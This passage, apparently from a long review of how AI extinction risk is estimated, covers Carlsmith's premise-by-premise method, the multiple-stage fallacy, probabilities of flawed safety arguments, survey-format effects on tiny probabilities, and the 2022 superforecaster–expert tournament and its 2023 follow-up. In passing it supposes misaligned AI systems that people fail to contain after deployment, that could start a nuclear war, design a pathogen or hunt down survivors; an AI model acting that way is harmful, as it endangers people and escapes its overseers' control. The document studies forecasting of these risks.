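| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave three premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith and roughly halved the other three, which made his total ten times lower. The total from Thorstad, a philosopher, is very low mostly because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. Replacing only those two figures with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total to about 0.7%.

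The overall estimates, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, don't show where they disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They disagree with him almost entirely about whether people could contain misaligned systems after deploying them, and how bad it would be if they couldn't.

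### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Yudkowsky's criticism of this method began with a forecast about Donald Trump. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 1.6% overall. After Trump had got through four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky named the mistake *the multiple stage fallacy*.

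One cause is failing to update after each stage. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver, at every stage, imagined the Trump of his original model instead of a Trump who had just won the earlier stages. The same mistake can occur in estimates of AI risk. Suppose controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal odds, and four things must go wrong for a catastrophe, each with a probability of 90% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each failure has a 50% chance when considered separately, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard. Given that the earlier failures have happened, the probabilities for the four steps are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 33%.

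People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. According to the Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy*, this fear of sounding overconfident can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero if the argument has enough steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%. A commenter on the reviews makes the good point that leaving a step out is the same as giving it 100%, so a step that nobody would have missed can have a probability very close to 100%.

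The catastrophe might also happen by a route that isn't on the list. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Nate Soares, who gave the estimate of more than 77%, thinks the long list of steps should belong to the case for survival, because survival is what requires many things to go right.

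Defenders reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so these errors all come from the numbers people put into it. Someone who guesses the total directly still has to make assumptions about incentives, testing and everything else, but nobody can see them. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Explicit steps also help people sort evidence. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which steps a finding supports.

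Lists can also push estimates up. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the chance of each. Even if each estimate is accurate, the total can be too high. Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a total of 40% if they are independent, but the true total could be close to 5% if all ten depend on the same unlikely development.

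Three cases give a little support to the critics' prediction that multiplying gives lower answers than direct judgement. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's product was 44%, but he stated 65%, partly because he was worried about this fallacy. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the product of medians needn't equal the median of everyone's products. These cases don't show which answer is more accurate, because a direct guess can be wrong too.

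Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by redoing his estimate with three premises, and got about 5% again. As he admits, this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better check would be to ask some people for the overall probability and others for the probability of each premise. If one person estimates both ways and the results differ a lot, they should recheck the individual premises before trusting either result.

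How much this matters depends on what the number is for. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, ranking risks to set priorities, and getting different groups to coordinate. Only the first requires an accurate probability, and they warn that quantifying a very uncertain risk can easily lead to overconfidence. Carlsmith published his figures mainly to help people disagree productively. The figures seem good enough for that, but a range of 1% to 40% is much less useful in a cost-benefit calculation.

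### When a safety argument has a flaw

An analyst can estimate every step carefully and still have overlooked something that ruins the argument. This is a particular problem for very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's probability of catastrophe holds only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

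P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes 100 in a million, for a total of about one in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more detailed calculation that lowered the report's estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total.

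Some published safety estimates are much lower than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument has a chance of error anywhere near that small.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by starting with how often scientists get things wrong. One study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions catch only some serious errors, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. A flaw can be in the theory, the model built on it, or the calculation. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists with a good theory predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the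 actual yield was 15 megatons. Their prediction was too low because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

A safety argument with about 30 steps put the risk that an earlier collider would create dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies without correcting for the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original bound still held.

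### What if the argument fails?

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. In the example above, raising it from 1% to 10% raises the total to about one in 1,000, while lowering it to one in a million gives a total of one in a million. This chance also depends on what counts as a flaw. If every small slip counts, flaws are common but most don't matter, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw should be low. If only errors that destroy the conclusion count, flaws are rarer and the chance of catastrophe given one is higher. A reader can easily exaggerate the risk by combining the high error rate from the first definition with the high chance of catastrophe from the second.

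If the argument is flawed, a reader must rely on what they would have believed without it, plus what they learn from its failure. The formula requires this estimate but doesn't supply it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument. But if, as they also say, we have very little idea what the figure should be, we have no good reason to put it above 0.15% either.

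This also means that the formula doesn't set a minimum probability for every far-fetched danger. It would if readers assumed the same 1% chance of disaster whenever a safety argument fails. They can't assume this for every danger, because 20,000 mutually exclusive disasters with a probability of one in 10,000 each would have a total probability of 200%. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning might suspect a mistake in the calculation, but a mistake is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other, so the estimate should stay at about one in ten million. A danger deserves a higher estimate when it has a plausible mechanism that only the safety argument rules out.

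A related objection is that, by this reasoning, we shouldn't drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. Their reply addresses what to do but doesn't estimate the probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers whether tiny probabilities of enormous harm would prohibit almost anything (Pascal's mugging), and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny.

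Adding backup arguments can also reduce the risk from flaws. A later safety paper on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each intended to hold if the previous one failed. If each had a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if all three relied on the same mistaken piece of physics, that chance could still be close to 1%.

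For AI, the formula mostly changes the estimates of people with extreme views. A reader who is 99% sure that Thorstad's reasoning is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 3%, should estimate it at about 0.03%. This is 1,500 times his figure, but less than a tenth of the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

The possibility that an argument is flawed also lowers very high estimates, so people on either side should allow for it in their own arguments. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall risk is about 80%. This is a much smaller change in the risk than the factor of 1,500, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to about 20%.

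Carlsmith's 5% estimate changes little by comparison. If his argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the estimate falls to 4.2%. Before settling on his numbers, he had also tried "hazily" to allow for two general doubts: specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it. A reader who lowers his estimate for either reason is counting the same doubt twice.

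## Asking people for very small probabilities

When people estimate a very small probability, whether they start from a base rate or an argument, the number they give can depend more on the format of the question than on what they know about AI.

FRI ran into this problem when it put some of the XPT's questions to the public. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and the probability that AI would cause extinction by then. Their medians were 5% and 2%, between those of the XPT superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the domain experts (6% and 3%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director says he wondered at first whether he could have just asked random people on the internet.

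FRI then asked the same group again, using a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
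| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower figures are hard to defend. On Freitas-Groff's figures, the chance of an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres hitting Earth by 2100 is about 1 in 1.9 million. If one in eight such impacts killed everyone, asteroids alone would account for the whole 1 in 15 million and leave nothing for nuclear war, pandemics or AI.

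The 5% estimate could still be wrong. FRI also asked the public what year humans would go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If the yearly risk is constant, this implies about an 11% chance of extinction by 2100. The public's estimate is therefore 1 in 9, 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million, depending on the question.

### Odds, examples or both

FRI switched to odds and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which change lowered the answers. It also surveyed the same people twice, and some may have changed their answers because they took the second survey as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

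Separating the causes would take at least two more versions of the survey, one with percentages and rare examples, and one with odds and only familiar events, such as the roll of a die. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results proposed roughly this and expected the examples to matter most. Another commenter expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people usually see odds in lotteries, and percentages in things like election forecasts, where most chances lie between 5% and 95%.

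The examples had some influence on the answers. Karger says that when FRI removed the rarest examples and asked again, several people chose the rarest one left. They may have meant only that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their number depends more on the list than on the risk from AI.

The evidence on odds is less clear. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an event less likely when its probability appears as "1 in 20" than as the equivalent "10 in 200". If "1 in X" seems smaller than it is, people should need a smaller X to express the same doubt, which would push their estimates up. FRI's respondents instead gave lower estimates. But Denes-Raj's experiments compared one ratio with another, so they don't show what happens when people switch from percentages.

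Small numbers can also pull an answer down when they are relevant to the question. Psychologists have found that people think an outcome is less likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen, even if they also know the total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A small group can't explain FRI's result, because a median of 1 in 15 million means about half the respondents gave that answer or a lower one.

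### Are experts less affected?

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought it had probably affected the XPT's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. FRI had not tested this on either group by September 2024, when Karger gave his interview.

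The superforecasters' other answers slightly support the employee's view. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million, so at least half of them were willing to give probabilities far below 1%.

Knowing about probability doesn't fully protect people from misjudging it, though. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologists Preston and Baratta found that people overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, and so did professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology. The experts may also have based their existing views on other people's percentages. The XPT's background materials listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. But the superforecasters could read the same list, so the list alone can't explain why the experts' estimates were higher.

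A much weaker effect than the one in the public survey would still matter. Another reader pointed out that the employee could be right even if asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. Then 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the gap between the groups would disappear. Nobody has shown an effect near this size for either group, but both could be less affected than the public and still be affected this much.

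### Errors near zero

Rounding is the simplest distortion. Some forecasting websites accept only whole percentages, and many people round to them anyway. A person who believes the chance is 0.1% must choose between 0%, which sounds like certainty, and 1%, which is ten times their estimate. They have little incentive to avoid rounding up, because reporting 1% instead of 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. A median of exactly 1%, such as the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from any cause, is therefore hard to interpret, since it could be a considered estimate or the smallest number that some of them felt comfortable writing down.

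People also disagree about what counts as a small probability. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether the chance was zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

In a plan for further research, Morris and FRI claim that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. A survey about extinction asks people to think about such an event, so the second error seems more likely in its results. The plan also describes a precautionary argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a 0.000001% forecast of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. A commenter replied that people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are much more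 likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse.

Even unbiased mistakes can raise a group's average, because nobody can report a probability below zero. Suppose everyone in a group has good reason to believe that a probability is 0.1%. A third of them report it correctly, a third report a figure one percentage point too high, and a third would go one point too low but have to stop at zero. The mean is then 0.4%, four times too high, while the median is still 0.1%. The median would also be too high if most of the group rounded up.

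*Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) gives this as one reason crowds tend to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. Another is that people who know they have little information may stay too close to their starting point.

### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about extinction several times. Its *FAQ* lists surveys from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so differences between the three years' results are unlikely to come from new wording.

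One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half of respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the question's framing made the danger look larger. The wording matters for comparisons because disempowerment wouldn't count as extinction in the XPT, and this version of the question had no deadline.

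AI Impacts asked other researchers a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. Any catastrophe that counts under the narrower question also counts under the broader one, so the probability for the narrower question can't be higher. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, though individuals may not have contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the broader question should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged, and in 2023 the median stayed at 5%.

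These differences are tiny next to the factor of 750,000 in FRI's survey, but they show that wording can change AI researchers' answers by at least a factor of two. None of the three versions tests how the researchers would respond to odds and rare examples.

### Better ways to ask

Asking for "1 in X" lets people express very small chances without counting zeros after a decimal point, and it removes the temptation to stop at 1%. In FRI's survey, this format changed the answers enormously, but the survey doesn't show that it makes people more accurate. The asteroid comparison suggests that the format and the examples together pushed the answers too low.

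Comparing the risk with events of known frequency has slightly more support. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. She used odds both times, so the change came from the comparison, which this time raised the estimate. However, this is only one person answering one question.

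A proper test needs many rare events whose frequencies are known to the researchers but not to the participants. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, was leading such a test in 2024. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. FRI also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

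Success with lightning questions might not carry over to questions about AI catastrophe, which has no base rate. Karger hopes to partly bridge the gap with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Today's base rate helps answer that question, but technology could change the rate by then.

Another approach is to have people rank risks before they give any numbers. FRI's plan includes a related method from psychophysics (the study of how people perceive physical quantities), in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison event. The evidence for ranking is indirect. In FRI's public survey, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in the second. People's views of how AI compares with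 other threats may be much more stable than their views of how likely any of them is. Ranking could also expose contradictions like the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because a person who sees both questions together can notice that one event includes the other. But a ranking can be converted into probabilities only if the list includes events of known frequency, and the choice of those events can influence the answer.

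There is stronger evidence for training, but mostly from other kinds of question. A review by Open Philanthropy found broad support for the idea that people can quickly learn to be well calibrated, and *Developing expert political judgment* studied the effect of training and practice in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. People learn calibration by comparing their forecasts with what happened, which barely works for rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. The problem is worse for existential risk, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-term stand-ins for the outcomes that matter.

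The last option is to leave the question alone and correct the answers afterwards, which researchers call recalibration. One common formula turns a group's forecast p into

t(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ are numbers fitted to past forecasts. If δ is 1, the formula raises the odds to the power γ, and any γ above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%. This has improved the calibration of group forecasts in geopolitics. With γ = 2, a forecast of 3% has its odds changed from 3/97 to 9/9,409, a probability of about 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would fall to about 0.0015%, so the experts' estimate would go from about eight times theirs to more than 60 times.

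Peker and Wilkening warn that 50% is often the wrong starting point. If the forecasters share a prior of 70% and their own information brings the average down to 60%, that information points towards a lower probability, but the standard formula moves the forecast up. They ask each person to guess the average of everyone else's forecasts as well. They then fit a line relating people's guesses to their own forecasts, and take the point where the two would be equal as the group's shared prior. Their correction is

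new odds = odds × (odds / prior odds)^k

where k controls the strength. With k = 1 and a prior of 50%, this again turns 3% into about 0.1%. With a prior of 1%, it turns 3% into almost 9%.

They tested the method on 910 tasks involving scientific statements, US state capitals, art prices and American football trivia, and report that it gave better calibration than several alternatives. None of those task sets was about rare events, and all the answers were known. There are no past AI extinctions to fit k to, so whether the correction should lower the experts' 3% or triple it depends on an estimate of the prior the experts started from.

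## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

FRI designed the XPT to combine the experts' knowledge of particular risks with the superforecasters' skill at turning information into probabilities, and hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts together. After four months of argument, few people on either side had changed their minds. The experts still put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

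### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to FRI's working paper. Hadshar reverses these figures, but her table contains forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the working paper must be right. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered the AI questions as domain experts.

Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within teams, mostly in written comment threads. The teams then exchanged arguments with one another. The final round of forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Each team also wrote up the main reasons for its members' forecasts.

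Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account of the tournament appears in Astral Codex Ten, counted 59 questions. FRI's later figure of 172 probably comes from counting each date as a separate question. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more.

FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for correctly predicting the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written rationales, because it wanted participants to improve each other's forecasts.

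Participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, and the reward depended on the predictions. Someone who believed the probability was 5% therefore had no obvious reason to report 0.4%. Some readers suspected that the money had lowered the forecasts, since nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, but the way rewards were decided makes this not very convincing. It also gave nobody a direct financial reason to get their own long-range forecast right.

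### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI and nuclear rows use the experts in those fields.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
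| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute described the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the nuclear experts' median for extinction was 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. If the AI experts had been more worried only because they knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, there would be no reason to expect such a similar ratio for nuclear war.

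The superforecasters' medians for the separate risks show how they thought AI differed from other dangers:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |

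The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Their median forecasts imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 150 pandemics. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because an AI system could hunt down survivors.

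The experts' medians imply that one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply one in six. The groups differ by a factor of only about 1.4 on this proportion, but by a factor of 5.6 on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, so most of the gap between their extinction forecasts comes from how likely they think a catastrophe is. The difficulty of reaching remote islands and uncontacted tribes is a good reason for a low extinction forecast, but it can't explain much of the disagreement.

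These calculations are rough because they combine medians. The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the four separate causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause, while their catastrophe medians add up to 8%, close to their overall 9%. The superforecasters may have been thinking of other causes of extinction, or rounding up to 1%. The pathogen figures, which no team had debated, also come from a single survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that a public discussion of biological risks would spread dangerous information.

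The two groups disagreed less about longer periods. For AI extinction, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. For AI catastrophe, the ratios were 35, seven and just under six. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous.

### How much individuals differed

Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools both groups' forecasts and reports them as yearly rates. Converted back into total probabilities for 2023 to 2100, the non-zero forecasts of AI extinction had a median of about 1%, a 5th percentile of about one in a million and a 95th percentile of 37%. The highest was about 92%. Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters.

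A commenter on FRI's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk looked surprisingly narrow. For the superforecasters, the upper bound was only twice the lower bound. That interval is for the median superforecaster's estimate, so it can be narrow even if individual superforecasters are very unsure or disagree with each other by a factor of 1,000.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. These risks are partly connected, since AI systems might start a nuclear war or design a pathogen, and several teams discussed both possibilities. But the pattern probably also reflects something more general, such as how fragile people think civilisation is or how comfortable they are writing down large numbers. Either would raise all of a person's estimates for reasons that aren't specific to AI.

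The groups disagreed much less about how to divide resources among the risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers. It also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on these risks yet. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear war more of the $50 billion. In Hadshar's view, this is because they saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks, even if it deserved less money overall than nuclear war. Someone can therefore accept the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate and still think that extra money should go to AI safety.

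### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI found that even the most active participants changed their forecasts little. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 soon after the tournament doesn't seem to have changed the forecasts much either. When FRI contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, most kept their numbers. By contrast, the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023.

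Some of the likely reasons are mundane. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also never got to know his team, about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

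McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with a participant who thought it was a mystery how an AI system could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. But he probably had other, similar doubts that never came up.

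In the teams' written rationales, both sides used the history of AI to support their views. Sceptics pointed out that AI had repeatedly missed the dates people predicted for human-level systems, while worried forecasters pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would let AI control critical systems. Sceptics expected people to refuse because of the risk, while worried forecasters expected them to hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. These points are reasonable, but it isn't obvious what someone who already knew them should have learned from reading them again.

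Different expectations about the next few years don't explain the gap. Astral Codex Ten quotes FRI's finding that the groups barely differed on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030. The superforecasters expected the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030 (both forecasts were too late), but this five-year difference is small compared with the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

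### Biased reasoning or different priors?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. Participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody could embarrass them by checking the answer soon. The lack of movement would be puzzling, they say, if participants had been ideal Bayesians weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

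Alternatively, people may have started from different priors and reasoned about equally well. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal Bayesians who share a prior can't go on disagreeing once they know each other's probabilities. If their priors differ, discussion may leave the ratio between their odds unchanged, and people who had already heard all the arguments shouldn't move at all. Both explanations therefore account for the failure to converge equally well.

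Extreme long-range forecasts don't settle the question either, because people with different priors can reach similar estimates on short-range questions once they have enough data. Suppose one person expects an event to happen 10% of the time and another expects 50%, and each treats their prior as worth ten observations. After the event has happened in 20 of 100 cases, they will estimate 19% and 23%. With no cases to observe, they stay at 10% and 50%. The XPT showed a similar pattern. Astral Codex Ten notes that the groups largely agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, for which there were good records. They disagreed most about things that had never happened.

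The overestimates are better evidence for bias, because a person can have an unusual prior and know that it is unusual. But overestimates can also arise innocently, because someone who knows little about other people's views can reasonably use their own and their friends' views as clues. McCluskey admits that he had been spending so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent advances were hype. Someone in that position would overestimate the general level of concern. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' views, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views. This seems to be because superforecasters know one another.

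Another problem with the bias explanation is that it should also apply to sceptics. A superforecaster who gives 0.1% for 2100 is as safe from early embarrassment as an expert who gives 20%. The two findings are about the most worried participants, so they can't explain why the sceptics didn't change their estimates.

Different priors seem to explain more of the results, including the similar ratios for AI and nuclear extinction and the tendency of people who worried about one risk to worry about the others. Bias may have widened the gap. A direct test would be to show people the real distribution of forecasts and check whether those who had overestimated the forecasts then revised their own.

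### The 2023 follow-up

Perhaps the XPT's participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or the best advocates for taking AI risk seriously weren't there. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with the 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants of FRI's 2023 study. The journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

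The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through a wider search.

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent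 31 hours.

FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI systems wouldn't count.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
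| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The difference between the medians fell by about a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's odds were still 208 times the sceptics' at the end, compared with 333 times at the start. The discussions may not have caused even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously that spring. Only one mentioned learning something about the underlying argument, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

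Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that a lack of engagement caused the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The evidence is stronger for the sceptics than for the worried group, who spent less than half as much time on the project. The worried participants might still have changed their views more if they had spent another 50 hours on the sceptics' case.

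The groups also disagreed about less severe disasters. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. The odds differ by a factor of about 47, which is much less than for existential catastrophe but still very large. As in the XPT, the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement.

### The search for a deciding question

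The main purpose of the study was to find "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour.

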